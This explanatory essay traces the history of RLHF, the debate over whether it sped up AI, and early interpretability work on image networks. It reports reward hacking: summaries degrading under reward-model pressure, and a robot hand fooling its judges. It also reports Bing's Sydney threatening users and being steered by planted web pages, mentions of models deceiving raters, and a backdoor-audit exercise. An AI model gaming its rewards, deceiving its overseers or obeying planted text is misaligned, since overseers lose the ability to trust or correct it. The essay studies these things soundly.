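In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues tried to fix the labelling. They collected judgements in large batches, which made quality easier to check. They also gave the labellers detailed instructions and answered their questions in a shared chat room. When choosing between two summaries, the labellers now agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, about as often as the researchers agreed with each other.

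"Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback" used 64,832 comparisons of Reddit summaries to train models built like GPT-3. Labellers preferred the summaries of a model with 1.3 billion parameters to the Reddit users' own 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times larger that was trained only to imitate the users' summaries. Some of the advantage came from the greater length of the summaries by models trained on comparisons. But after a correction for length, labellers still preferred the summaries of a 6.7-billion-parameter model about 65% of the time. The models also wrote good summaries of news articles without any training on news.

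The method still had its earlier weakness. As the researchers trained the summarization model harder to score well on an early version of the reward model, the summaries improved at first and then got worse. Eventually the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with people's preferences.

Stiennon and colleagues spent thousands of hours of labellers' time on comparisons, and could not afford to collect an equal amount of high-quality summaries for a rival model to imitate. They therefore showed only that learning from careful comparisons beats imitating summaries written by Reddit users, not that it beats imitating equally careful examples.

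### From InstructGPT to ChatGPT

GPT-3 continues text, so a customer who typed an instruction might get back a list of similar instructions. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, used the method to train it to follow instructions. About 40 contractors first wrote examples of good answers, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them. The contractors then ranked four to nine of the model's answers to each of many other prompts. Ranking is an efficient way to collect comparisons, since a ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairs. OpenAI trained a reward model on the rankings, then used reinforcement learning to train GPT-3 to produce answers that the reward model scored highly. It called the resulting models InstructGPT.

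Labellers preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion parameters, labellers preferred InstructGPT's answers 85% of the time, or 71% when GPT-3's prompt included worked examples. The final training run for the larger InstructGPT model used 60 petaflop/s-days of computing, less than 2% of the 3,640 used to train GPT-3.

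The labellers who preferred the small model were judging which answer served the customer better, not testing which model knew more or reasoned better. OpenAI's announcement, *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), suggested that the training "unlocks" abilities GPT-3 already had but which were difficult to bring out with prompts. Scores on several standard language benchmarks fell, but the researchers recovered most of the loss by mixing some of GPT-3's original training into the process. A good part of the improvement came from imitating the contractors' examples, before any reinforcement learning.

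Some of the gains were in safety. On tasks such as summarising a document, InstructGPT made things up in 21% of its answers, compared with 41% for GPT-3. It wrote about 25% less toxic text than GPT-3 when the prompt asked for respectful answers, but more when the prompt asked for toxic text. It was no less biased. During training, the labellers put helpfulness to the user first, even where the request might be harmful.

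In January 2022, OpenAI made InstructGPT the default for paying users of its language models and described this as the first use of its alignment research in a product. The versions on sale were trained slightly differently from those in the paper. VentureBeat's *OpenAI debuts ChatGPT and GPT-3.5 series as GPT-4 rumors fly* quotes Scale, a data-labelling company that had supplied labels for OpenAI's earlier experiments. According to Scale, the 2022 model text-davinci-002 learned by imitating human examples and the best-scoring outputs of other models, and only its successor, text-davinci-003, used full RLHF.

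ChatGPT appeared in the same week as text-davinci-003. OpenAI (2022) wrote in the launch post that it had used "the same methods as InstructGPT", with small changes to the data collection. Contractors wrote conversations, playing both the user and the assistant, and later ranked alternative replies. OpenAI started from a newer model in the GPT-3.5 series. It warned that ChatGPT was often too wordy, partly because the contractors had preferred longer answers that looked more thorough. Stiennon and colleagues had found a similar bias towards length in their reward models two years earlier.

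### After ChatGPT

Other companies soon did the same. In mid-2023, *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) described RLHF as the central method for fine-tuning the leading language models, and listed OpenAI's GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Bard and a model from Meta among those that used it.

They also argued that some of the method's problems can't be solved within it, because people can reward only what they notice. In one experiment, judges who saw a robotic hand in flat images thought it was grasping an object, when it had only learned to move between the object and the viewer. In another, people checking a model's summaries missed more than half of the serious errors, even with unlimited time. A system trained on human approval can earn reward from such mistakes, and the problem should get worse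 as systems take on work that is harder for people to judge.

Researchers also found ways to use the comparisons without the rest of the machinery. The modified reward in the 2019 paper has a known best solution, in which the trained system's probability for a text is proportional to ρ(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β). Anyone can turn this round to get the score from the probabilities:

r(x, y) = β · log(π(y|x) / ρ(y|x)) + a term that depends only on the prompt

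*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) trains the language model directly on people's choices between answers, without the separate reward model and reinforcement learning of the older procedure. It expresses the reward through the language model's own probabilities plus a term that depends only on the prompt, which cancels when two answers to the same prompt are compared. The method matched or beat the older procedure in tests of sentiment, summarisation and short dialogue, and was much simpler to run.

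Laboratories now also use reinforcement learning on tasks where a program can check the result, such as mathematics problems with known answers or code that must pass tests. These rewards need no human comparisons or model of human preferences. But no program can check whether a letter of condolence strikes the right tone, so rewards for such work still depend on human judgement. Training on human preferences is therefore one stage among several, and the newer methods help most with skills that are easy to check.

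### What intent and downstream use say

On the intent test, the four papers lean towards safety to different degrees. Christiano and colleagues worried in 2017 about "misalignment between our values and the objectives of our RL systems", but also hoped to extend the reach of machine learning. The 2018 agenda is the clearest case because its whole purpose was to produce agents that act "in accordance with the user's intentions". Stiennon and colleagues wrote in 2020 that their methods were "motivated in part by longer-term concerns about the misalignment of AI systems".

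The 2019 paper is hard to give a single label because Ziegler and colleagues considered the work "important both from a capability and safety perspective". On the capability side, they argued that a model that only imitates text never learns to correct the mistakes it makes when generating its own text. Their safety reason was that several proposals for supervising advanced AI, including recursive reward modelling, require people and machines to discuss complicated matters in ordinary language.

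An informed reader of either paper could also have foreseen chatbots, the kind of product that later made the method famous. Ziegler and colleagues singled out dialogue as a particularly relevant use, and Stiennon and colleagues put it first in a list of possible applications. Stiennon and colleagues also warned that people could use the technique to make language models more persuasive and manipulative, and that it might put many workers out of work.

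The evidence of downstream use is unusually good because OpenAI documented it. The company's announcement of InstructGPT cites the 2017 and 2020 papers as the alignment research behind the product, and its launch post for ChatGPT refers to InstructGPT. Some of the researchers who developed the method also helped apply it. Christiano and Jan Leike co-wrote both the 2017 paper and the InstructGPT paper, and OpenAI's alignment team ran the InstructGPT project.

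Later safety research also used RLHF. Ouyang and colleagues point to work on summarising whole books, where people cannot easily check the result, and to several proposals that use RLHF as one component of aligning superhuman systems. Commercial use has far more users. The counterfactual test considers whether it also made more capable AI arrive sooner.

InstructGPT is hard to classify with the downstream-use test because the same training run made the model more useful to customers and halved the rate at which it made things up. The training also made the model more obedient, which improves safety only when the person giving the instructions means no harm.

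## Reward learning: did the papers speed up AI?

OpenAI's own documents leave little doubt that it used the reward-learning papers to build ChatGPT, but they don't show that this made capable AI arrive any sooner. The fullest public argument about that began in January 2023, eight weeks after ChatGPT appeared, when Christiano defended his 2017–2020 work at OpenAI in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, a post on the online forum LessWrong. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum, replied that ChatGPT had probably been worth billions of dollars of extra investment in AI, and that most of its success was due to RLHF.

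### Christiano's defence

Christiano has believed since 2015 that the simplest plausible way to align an AI system is to have people evaluate its actions, perhaps with help from other AI systems, and train it to act in ways they rate highly. He expected simple versions of this to fail because people find it hard to evaluate consequences, and because a system might behave well until it could do damage too quickly for anyone to respond. He wanted to work on those problems. But before 2017, most of the machine-learning researchers he talked to thought the basic method was impractical because of the cost of human judgements, so they took no interest in what might go wrong with it later.

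Christiano's first premise was that basic solutions must come before harder ones. A researcher who warns that RLHF will fail in some exotic way will persuade few people if nobody has built it, and even fewer if existing models misbehave in ordinary ways that RLHF would fix. Building RLHF also lets researchers check their warnings against a real system. Christiano thought the safety community was taking weak arguments too seriously because it lacked such checks.

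He also argued that more ambitious proposals need the same parts, including debate, in which AI systems argue before a human judge, and recursive reward modelling. Both require a system to learn from a small number of expensive human judgements, which the 2017 paper had made practical. Critics of RLHF have also adopted this description of its purpose. A forum post about the survey by Casper and colleagues, *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of RLHF*, quotes Christiano calling the method a "basic solution" meant to make harder problems easier to work on.

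In the comments, Christiano raised a difficulty for both premises. Most of the follow-up work had not gone well with GPT-3 and seemed to start working only with later models. He had expected debate and similar methods to become interesting with models the size of Curie, one of the smaller GPT-3 models, and was wrong by a factor of about a hundred. Safety researchers could therefore have waited for someone else to build RLHF and spent the time on approaches better suited to small models. He found this the most compelling argument against the value of his work. It implies that starting early enabled less safety research than he had hoped, but not that RLHF did any harm.

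His other two premises are about the downsides. The first is that somebody else would have developed RLHF anyway. More generally, he expects safety researchers to add little to the total speed of AI progress, because they are few, they are not trying to speed it up, and each extra person in a crowded field adds less than the last. The second is that delaying progress now makes it faster later.

### The commercial bottleneck

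Habryka was "very confused" that anyone could call RLHF unimportant to profits so soon after ChatGPT. He thought RLHF was approximately the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3. He guessed that ChatGPT was equivalent to about $10 billion of investment in capabilities research, because it had started a race between Google and Microsoft and raised OpenAI's value. He credited at least half of that impact to RLHF.

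Habryka was arguing that RLHF made language models easier to control, not that it made them cleverer. He thought companies had been unable to control the models well enough to sell them, and that the biggest problem with earlier chatbots was that they said controversial things. A company could try to fix this by writing examples of good behaviour for a model to imitate, but he expected that to take much more work and give less control than RLHF. He recalled making this case to safety researchers for two years before ChatGPT came out.

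He also cited as evidence that in the year and a half between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, no capabilities laboratory except Anthropic had set up its own RLHF system. He discounted Anthropic because many of its staff had come from OpenAI. (The gap was closer to two and a half years, which helps his argument.) DeepMind did publish a chatbot called Sparrow in September 2022 that learned from human judgements. But one of its authors, Geoffrey Irving, had led OpenAI's first team for applying RLHF to language models, so Sparrow is not much evidence of independent invention either.

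Christiano instead attributed ChatGPT's success to OpenAI training it to talk directly with ordinary users and making it very easy to try. In his view, people had not noticed how good language models already were, and they found out all at once. He thought a chatbot trained only to imitate good conversations would have had a very similar effect, and that earlier chatbots had failed mainly because their underlying models were far weaker.

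Habryka was wrong that RLHF was nearly the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3. ChatGPT ran on a newer model, OpenAI had trained it on conversations, and anyone could use it for free. OpenAI had also been selling instruction-following models to developers since January 2022 without setting off a boom. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, guessed that a clumsier mixture of imitation and careful prompting would have impressed journalists and investors about as much. Matthew Barnett, another commenter, disagreed. He had run small Turing tests on one of the earlier models and found the results unimpressive, but on the day ChatGPT came out, it struck him as much better at dialogue.

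They also disagreed about what OpenAI would have done without the safety researchers. Christiano believed that ChatGPT came from the team of John Schulman, a reinforcement learning specialist who had turned to language models after GPT-3 succeeded. He wrote that such a person "would pretty obviously do this or something else equally good." Habryka answered that Schulman also cared about safety, and might have left RLHF alone if someone had argued forcefully that it would help to commercialise AI. Christiano doubted it, because he thought Schulman wanted to make useful things. Both were guessing about Schulman's motives, so their exchange is weak evidence about whether the invention was inevitable.

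### From dollars to weeks

At first Christiano thought the $10 billion figure was unreasonable. Investment in AI also depended on the existence of OpenAI, decisions at Google, Microsoft's willingness to spend, the release of GPT-3 and much else. If each of these received credit on the same scale, he objected, the total would be far more than the investment to be explained. He asked Habryka for his estimate of how much money was going into AI in 2023.

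Habryka guessed that total AI investment would be $200–500 billion. About $100 billion of this would go to new companies and organisations, and most of the rest would be spent inside firms such as Google and Microsoft. He thought that investment varied by about half from year to year, and that about half of this variation, or $50–125 billion, depended on things like which products succeeded. $10 billion would be 8–20% of that amount, which he thought was about right for what he considered by far the biggest AI product in years.

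Much of the disagreement then disappeared. Christiano had not realised how broadly Habryka was counting. An extra $10 billion on top of $200–500 billion is 2–5%, and he was probably happy to agree to that. He also withdrew part of his complaint about the credits. Suppose a hundred independent causes each push investment up or down by $10 billion. Many of them cancel out, so the typical swing in the total is only

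√100 × $10 billion = $100 billion,

and not $1,000 billion. Ten billion dollars for a single cause is therefore less extravagant than it sounds.

The total is a weak point, though. Another commenter calculated that four large companies investing $50 billion each could each hire about 55,000 people for AI, which seemed far too many for one year. He guessed that the major companies together invested about $50 billion. A smaller total makes Habryka's claim more dramatic, because $10 billion would be 10% of $100 billion.

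Christiano guessed that 2–5% more investment would bring advanced AI one to two weeks sooner, or less than a week sooner if the increase lasted only a year. He did not show his working, but a simple model gives similar numbers. If investment doubles every year, a permanent 2% increase brings the spending schedule forward by about 10 days, and a 5% increase by about 26 days. The real effect should be smaller, because progress also depends on ideas and trained people, which money cannot buy immediately.

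Habryka's estimate was higher, at 8–16 weeks, though he described it as not enormously far from Christiano's. He thought the money that followed ChatGPT would go more directly towards human-level AI than most AI investment, and so do perhaps three to five times as much to bring it closer. He also saw a small chance that ChatGPT had made a huge difference to the race between companies.

Christiano later added an estimate of his own contribution in a footnote. He "wildly" guessed that he was among the hundred people who had done most to accelerate AI in 2017–2020, but not among the top ten. He thought he had sped up progress by a few tenths of a percent during those years and brought powerful AI closer by perhaps a few days. The arithmetic is consistent. Four years is 1,461 days, and 0.3% of that is

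1,461 × 0.003 ≈ 4.4 days.

| Who made the estimate | What it covers | How much sooner |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano | A 2–5% increase in total AI investment | 1–2 weeks |
| Christiano | OpenAI's decision to release ChatGPT | 1–4 weeks |
| Habryka | ChatGPT, including its effects on the race between companies | 8–16 weeks |
| Christiano, in the footnote | His own work on RLHF and early language models in 2017–2020 | A few days |

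The last row covers one person's work, including his part in training early language models, and the RLHF papers had many authors, so it is not an estimate for RLHF. A few days is a lot for one person, and Christiano acknowledged in the same footnote that it would be wrong to dismiss it as "not that important". This acknowledgement is much softer than the main text of the post.

The rows about ChatGPT aren't estimates for RLHF either. Habryka gave RLHF at least half the credit for ChatGPT, which would make its share at least four to eight weeks. Christiano thought a chatbot without RLHF would have done nearly as well, so his figure for RLHF would be a small fraction of one to four weeks. They had come fairly close on the effect of ChatGPT, and most of their remaining disagreement was about whether ChatGPT had needed RLHF.

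### Two models and a chatbot called Sydney

The ideal way to measure what RLHF added is to compare two models that differ only in that respect. The closest available pair in early 2023 was OpenAI's text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, of which only text-davinci-003 had full RLHF. Christiano had seen comparisons that suggested "real but modest effects". A commenter who had worked with OpenAI's models most days for about a year agreed. For his purposes, the big improvement in quality had come between the original GPT-3 and text-davinci-002, and the improvement from there to text-davinci-003 was much less clear.

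This is decent evidence for Christiano, but text-davinci-002 had also learned partly from outputs that people rated highly. The comparison therefore isolates the effect of the reward model and reinforcement learning, not of training on people's ratings in general. One commenter argued that the earlier model's training was also a kind of reinforcement learning. If "RLHF" includes any training on people's ratings, we can learn little about its value by comparing these two models. OpenAI may also have changed the training data between them.

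In February 2023, Microsoft released a chatbot for its search engine, Bing. The chatbot, which sometimes called itself Sydney, soon insulted and threatened some users. Habryka saw this as new evidence. The independent writer Gwern had guessed that Microsoft trained Sydney for a few months with the best available alternative to RLHF. Habryka wrote that, if Gwern was right, using RLHF instead of that alternative determined whether a product could survive commercially.

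The argument depends on Gwern's guess, and there are other explanations for Sydney's behaviour even if the guess was right. A commenter thought Microsoft had trained it badly. Sydney often repeated itself, much more than text-davinci-002 or Google's LaMDA, neither of which had been through RLHF. Sydney could also search the web, and users planted pages there to steer it. It ran on an early version of GPT-4, a different model from ChatGPT's. Habryka offered to bet that more imitation training without RLHF would still leave Sydney with much worse failures than ChatGPT.

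Another commenter suggested that RLHF may do little to improve a model's good answers but more to prevent its bad ones, and that companies decide whether to release a product largely by its bad answers. If so, ordinary tests would show only a small gain from RLHF, as Christiano said, while the commercial gain could still be large, as Habryka said. This depends partly on the product. A writer who asks for five drafts can use the best one and ignore the rest, but a search company has to worry about any bad answer that newspapers might report.

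### "Someone else would have done it"

Habryka objected to the claim that RLHF was inevitable because, he recalled, people who worked on it had justified it in earlier conversations partly by saying that the work would probably not happen without them. Christiano replied that he had always thought somebody would do it sooner or later. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Paul Christiano — Preventing an AI takeover* (2023), that his work on RLHF was "mostly a case of acceleration."

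Another commenter argued that if people would have developed RLHF anyway, Christiano's work made no difference and he deserves no credit for it, but if they wouldn't have, his work advanced capabilities and did harm.

Christiano rejected both halves of this argument. He thought that bringing something forward matters even if it was certain to happen, and that most science and engineering has its effects by making things happen sooner. Otherwise, scaling up language models made no difference either, since somebody would eventually have done that too. He also argued that if RLHF did advance capabilities, that harm should be weighed against the benefits, and doesn't by itself prove that the harm was greater.

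This argument seems right but incomplete. Timing matters for the harm as well as the benefit, so Christiano needs some reason to think that the head start helped safety researchers more than companies. His reason was that his team did the work before it was commercially important. GPT-2 would not have been much of a product in 2019 even with RLHF, so companies gained little from having the method so early, while safety researchers could move on to harder problems.

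His mistake about Curie matters here because, if the next methods needed models a hundred times larger than he had expected, safety researchers did not gain much from those early years either. In that case, both the harm and the benefit of the head start come mostly from 2021 and 2022, when language models had become good enough to sell and were becoming good enough to study. His claim that others would soon have done the same is also most plausible for those years.

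### Does delay store up faster progress?

If nobody had made language models pleasant to use, they would still have become more capable, but fewer people would have noticed. Christiano expected that people would then have discovered what the models could do later and more suddenly, and that investment would have risen faster when they did. He would rather it cost $10 billion to train a transformative AI system than $1 billion, because a field that already spends heavily has less room to increase its spending suddenly. He also expects most useful safety work to happen late, once researchers can study systems that are close to dangerous, so he thinks gaining time early is not worth losing the same amount at the end.

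In the October 2023 interview with Patel, he guessed that if AI development slowed by a year at that point, the field would later make up half of that year, or perhaps two-thirds, because researchers would find the easy improvements faster. The net delay would then be about four to six months. If speedups are offset in the same proportion, Habryka's 8–16 weeks shrink to roughly three to eight weeks.

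By then Christiano also said that the publicity around ChatGPT had probably done more harm than good, though he was unsure. He thought slower AI development was good on balance. But governments had begun to prepare much faster than before, and if ChatGPT had not drawn attention to AI, GPT-4 or one of its successors probably would have, with less time left before AI became dangerous.

Christiano's argument is more convincing about investment than about competition. Early investment may well mean slower growth later. But Habryka was most worried that ChatGPT had drawn more companies into the race, and that firms as large as Google and Microsoft would be less careful than the existing laboratories and would make regulation harder. Christiano's argument gives no reason to expect these companies to drop out later. One commenter was less gloomy about regulation, because large companies sometimes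 favour rules that their smaller competitors can't afford to follow.

### Making models useful

Some critics worry less that RLHF sped up AI than that it did little to make AI safer. Contractors who compare answers mostly teach a reward model how they want tasks done, for example that summaries should be accurate and replies polite. The critics say a system trained on those preferences is easier to sell but may be no safer once it is powerful enough to deceive the people who rate it. Hendrycks and Mazeika also point out that users prefer smarter systems. If so, training for user satisfaction rewards capability as well.

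Christiano accepts much of this. When Patel asked whether alignment research might be a kind of capabilities research, Christiano answered that getting AI to do what people want is part of what makes the technology work. Alignment research reduces the risk that AI systems will seize power, but it contributes to the other harms of AI. For example, an authoritarian ruler today depends on the cooperation of many people, but might not if AI systems reliably obeyed him.

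He nevertheless thinks it unwise to slow AI down by withholding methods that make it do what people want. *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* compares this to campaigning to keep the tax system badly designed so that irritated voters will resist new taxes. Christiano concedes that such a tactic might suit someone who only wants lower taxes, which implies that withholding these methods might suit someone who only wants less AI.

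Christiano's better reply is that a rule against useful methods would rule out most realistic safety research. If a method makes AI systems reliably do what their designers intend, companies will want it. Safety researchers who avoided everything of commercial value would have to avoid most engineering, and would then have little experience of making ideas work when they most needed it. He has argued elsewhere that ten units of safety progress along with one unit of capabilities progress are better than one unit of safety progress alone.

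That is a good argument against a complete ban, but it doesn't show that any particular paper had a ratio of ten to one. Contrary to what Christiano told Patel, alignment research could do net harm even if the only problem with fast progress were the lack of time for alignment. A method that sped up capabilities by 2% and alignment by 1% would do so.

Christiano says that each RLHF project needs an argument that it helps with some important failure, and that "a vague association" between progress in RLHF and progress in alignment isn't enough. He was most interested in tasks where people can't easily judge the results, in failures too rare or too damaging to learn from by trial and error, and in cases where a model seems to have information that it doesn't give its users.

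The 2018 agenda does well by this standard because it was largely about tasks that people cannot judge unaided. The case for the 2017 paper depends on the premise that basic solutions must come first. The 2020 summarisation paper is harder to defend. Christiano describes it as polishing the 2019 result "to the point where it seemed to be production-ready", after which some of the team began to apply it to products. The best reason to call it safety research is probably its finding that summaries get worse when training pushes too hard for a high score from the reward model, which is a small example of a failure that people worry about in more powerful systems.

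### Evidence since 2023

Researchers could test whether ChatGPT needed RLHF by training two versions of one base model, spending the same amount on human labour for each. For one version, people would write good answers for the model to imitate. For the other, they would compare the model's answers for full RLHF. Hostile users would then try to provoke both versions. A large difference in how often they gave bad answers would support Habryka, and a small one would support Christiano. Microsoft could also settle the argument over Sydney by describing how it trained the system.

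Direct Preference Optimization, published later in 2023, got good results without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. This suggests that companies could have managed without the full RLHF process. It is weaker evidence that they could have managed without the earlier papers, since the method still learned from human comparisons and was derived from the mathematics of RLHF.

The two men did not pursue the connection between RLHF and larger models. Christiano thought the better argument against safety researchers concerned their part in training language models, "not the RLHF stuff." But in *Building Anthropic*, a conversation among the company's founders that Anthropic published, Amodei says RLHF was the whole reason for scaling the models up, because "the models weren't smart enough to do RLHF on top of." If that is right, some of the effects of OpenAI's larger models are also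 effects of the interest in RLHF. Amodei was describing his own motives years later, however, and OpenAI had other reasons to build larger models.

Evidence will probably never settle some of these disagreements, because nobody can observe how many weeks sooner AI advances for a given sum of money, or how investment would have grown without ChatGPT. There is only indirect evidence. The journalist Karen Hao reported in 2025 that after GPT-3, Jeff Dean, then head of Google's AI research, urged colleagues to pool their computing power for one giant model, and that Google's leaders did not take up the idea until ChatGPT alarmed them. Her account supports Habryka's belief that ChatGPT brought investment forward, but a chatbot trained without RLHF might have alarmed Google just as much.

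## Interpretability papers and how their label changed

Interpretability research studies what happens inside a trained network and why it gives the outputs it does. Unlike reward learning, it doesn't change how the network behaves. In their 2020 database, Riedel and Deibel marked one of that year's best-known interpretability projects as "not TAI safety research", although interpretability papers might seem easy to call safety research, since a picture of what one neuron detects doesn't improve anyone's benchmark score. Recent counts of safety papers, however, put interpretability ahead of every other topic.

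### Pictures of what neurons detect

The neurons of a network are small calculations arranged in layers. Each takes in numbers from the layer before it and puts out one number, its activation. When the activation is above zero, researchers say the neuron "fires". In *Feature Visualization*, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) investigated what kind of image makes a given neuron fire. They studied InceptionV1, an image classifier that had about 10,000 neurons and had won a well-known competition in 2014.

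Their method turns training round. In training, the images stay fixed and the network changes. Here the network stays fixed and the image changes. The software starts from random noise, works out how a tiny change to each part of the image would affect the neuron's activation, and moves the whole image a little in the direction that raises it:

new image = old image + step size × (∂activation / ∂image)

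Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert repeated this step 2,560 times for each picture. On its own, this process produces an image full of fine static that excites the neuron but never occurs in a photograph. To prevent this, they shifted, rotated and rescaled the image slightly at random before each step, so that only patterns that still excited the neuron after these changes could build up.

Searching for photographs that make a neuron fire is simpler than building an image from noise, but the photographs can mislead. Many of the photographs that most strongly activate one neuron in InceptionV1 show clocks, although the neuron responds to the curve of the rim. Everything in an image built from noise is there because it made the neuron fire more.

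Google Research's announcement of the work, also called *Feature Visualization* (2017), describes a progression through the network's layers from edges to textures, patterns and parts of objects. Some neurons did not fit this progression, including one that responded to cats, foxes and the bodies of cars. The researchers concluded that single neurons are not necessarily the right units for understanding a network.

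The pictures also did not show how a neuron affects the network's final answer. Google's *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018) took up that problem. *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* (2019), by researchers at Google and OpenAI, moved from single neurons to combinations of them. The researchers ran a million photographs through InceptionV1 and recorded how strongly each neuron in a layer fired at one random spot in each photograph. Software then placed the million records on a flat map, with similar ones close together. The researchers divided the map into squares, averaged the records in each square, and drew a picture of each average with the 2017 method. On one map, the pictures change from animal fur to paws, then to sandy ground and then to open water.

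The atlas also helped people find the network's mistakes. It had learned to tell woks from frying pans partly by the food around them, and OpenAI's *Introducing Activation Atlases* (2019) reports that adding noodles to the corner of an image fooled it 45% of the time. Other tricks that people designed using the atlas worked up to 93% of the time.

### How a network detects a curve

An atlas shows what a layer can represent but not how the network computes it. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) opened "Thread: Circuits", a series of articles that tried to explain the computation itself. It made three claims, which it called speculative: networks consist of features that people can understand, such as detectors for curves or floppy ears; the connections between features form "circuits" that people can also understand; and similar features and circuits appear in different networks.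 The evidence for the third claim was only anecdotal.

The simplest example is a family of ten neurons in an early layer of InceptionV1. Each responds to curves with a radius of about 60 pixels facing a particular direction, and together they cover most directions. They get most of their input from cruder curve detectors in the previous layer. Each connection has a weight, a number that measures how strongly the earlier neuron excites the later one (if positive) or inhibits it (if negative). A five-by-five grid of weights connects each crude detector to each full detector, with one weight for each nearby position in the image. When the two detectors face the same way, the positive weights in this grid form a curve.

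In effect, the full detector checks whether there is a piece of curve with the right slant at each point along an arc. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it has a weight of +1 on crude detectors of the right slant at five points, a weight of −1 on detectors of the opposite curve at the same points, and a fixed −3 added to the total. A curve that matches at all five points gives

5 × 1 − 3 = 2,

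and the neuron fires. A short bend that matches at only two points gives 2 − 3 = −1, and a curve that bends the other way gives −5 − 3 = −8. The network replaces negative totals with zero, so the neuron does not fire in either case. The real circuit also has many small weights that nobody has explained.

In *Curve Detectors*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) tested in several ways whether these neurons detect curves or something that tends to come with curves. They rotated images and watched one neuron stop firing as the next started. They drew artificial curves, some of which excited a neuron up to 24 standard deviations above its average. Cammarata also sorted more than 800 images by hand, without seeing how strongly one of the neurons had responded to them. The images that excited it most were reliably curves. But it fired weakly at many images that he had not classed as curves, and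 by the researchers' conservative measure, clear and imperfect curves accounted for only 55% of its output. They attributed the rest mainly to labelling errors and noisy images, and closer inspection did reveal faint curves that Cammarata had missed.

The best evidence for this explanation comes from *Curve Circuits* (2021), in which Cammarata and colleagues set the weights of a small network by hand, without training, following their account of how curve detectors work. The network's neurons responded to artificial curves of many sizes and directions in roughly the same way as the detectors learned through training. This would be unlikely if the account were plausible but wrong.

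InceptionV1 has a neuron that detects cars by looking for windows above wheels. In the next layer, the network spreads this information over several neurons that mainly detect dogs. Olah and colleagues called this "superposition" and suggested that it lets a network store more features than it has neurons, which works as long as cars and dogs rarely appear together. A neuron that responds to several unrelated things is called "polysemantic". If two connected neurons each respond to five things, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible connections, which makes the circuit much harder to read.

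Another objection was the amount of labour involved. The team expected to study the curve detectors for a week but spent months on them, and they were only ten neurons out of 10,000. The team replied that the basics of a family of neurons are usually clear at a glance, and that only the full investigation is slow.

### The reasons the researchers gave

The intent test gives different answers for these papers depending on which document one reads. *Feature Visualization* opens with "a growing sense that neural networks need to be interpretable to humans", but does not mention advanced AI or catastrophe. The two companies that produced the activation atlas emphasized different things. In Google's announcement, Carter (2019) began with networks that tag photographs and steer cars, and called how they work "a bit of a mystery". In OpenAI's post, Olah and Ludwig Schubert wrote that "our lack of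 understanding handicaps our ability to audit neural networks", and called the project "safety-relevant research".

*Zoom In*, by Olah and colleagues, returned to scientific aims. It compared their work with the discovery of cells under the microscope and argued that interpretability should become a natural science with falsifiable claims. *Curve Detectors* aimed to help settle a dispute over whether neurons have meanings at all. It added that if every neuron and circuit had a meaning, it should be possible to reverse-engineer networks completely, but it did not say what that would be for.

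Olah did have a safety case, and it was public by then. In November 2019, four months before *Zoom In*, the safety researcher Evan Hubinger set it out in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, after long conversations with him. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most of what people can.) Olah replied that the account was pretty accurate. He saw four benefits, in this order of importance:

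- Auditing. Developers could inspect a system before release and start again if it had learned something dangerous. Olah's team at OpenAI practised with a game in which one researcher secretly altered a network, for example so that it labelled pictures containing both cats and dogs as rifles. Another then had to find the change without looking at the network's mistakes.
- Deliberate design. If researchers knew why their systems worked, they could stop building them by trial and error and would understand better how they fail.
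- Feedback on process. People could reward a system for reaching its answer in the right way, much as teachers ask students to show their work. The danger is that it might learn only to look right.
- "Microscope AI". Instead of building an AI that acts in the world, people could train a network on data, look inside to see what it had learned, and make the decisions themselves. Olah doubted that this could compete with AI that acts.

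So the motive was mixed from the start. Olah had published visualisations of networks since at least 2015, before he co-wrote "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", and he may well have continued without any worry about advanced AI. He also stressed that not everyone in his circle shared his views on safety. He later co-founded Anthropic, which justifies interpretability much more openly on safety grounds.

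### "Not TAI safety research"

The label comes from *RAFT* (Alex, Lifland and colleagues, 2021), a test of language models on eleven classification tasks that people would otherwise give to research assistants. One task was to predict whether Riedel and Deibel had classed an item as research on the safety of transformative AI (TAI). The 50 labelled examples for this task were chosen at random and are public on Hugging Face, a site that hosts machine-learning datasets. They include "Thread: Circuits", labelled "not TAI safety research".

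Riedel and Deibel assigned their labels largely by hand, and no language model or hired worker produced that one. Riedel told Alex and colleagues that the pair had "undoubtedly made mistakes". The task is also hard for outsiders. Paid non-experts who followed the same written instructions scored 0.609, on a scale where perfect agreement with Riedel and Deibel scores 1 and always giving the more common label scores 0.344.

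The thin description of "Thread: Circuits" in the database is not enough to explain its label. The abstract is a single sentence about what people could learn by putting great effort into reverse-engineering one network, and a reader who saw nothing else would have no reason to think of safety. But five items in the same sample have no abstract at all and still count as safety research. Some have titles that suggest the label, such as "Economics of the singularity", but Stuart Russell's "Learning agents for uncertain environments", from 1998, does not. Whoever labelled it must have known something about the paper or its author, and Olah's work was at least as well known in these circles in 2020.

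A better explanation is the rule about motive. Riedel and Deibel excluded any paper that its authors would probably have written even without concerns about transformative AI, and they named the interpretability of deep networks as a borderline topic, closer to near-term concerns. *Zoom In* gives a scientific reason for the work, and Olah's earlier record suggests that he would have done something similar anyway. The same sample includes one of his 2015 essays, also labelled as not safety research.

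The rule does not settle the matter, though. It did not require papers to state a motive, because some authors leave it out, and Olah's motive had been public on a popular safety forum for months. Riedel and Deibel also accepted two papers about explaining machine learning to policymakers, customers and other outsiders. It is hard to see why a test of concern about transformative AI would include a workshop report on explanations for stakeholders and exclude "Thread: Circuits", so at least one of these labels is probably wrong.

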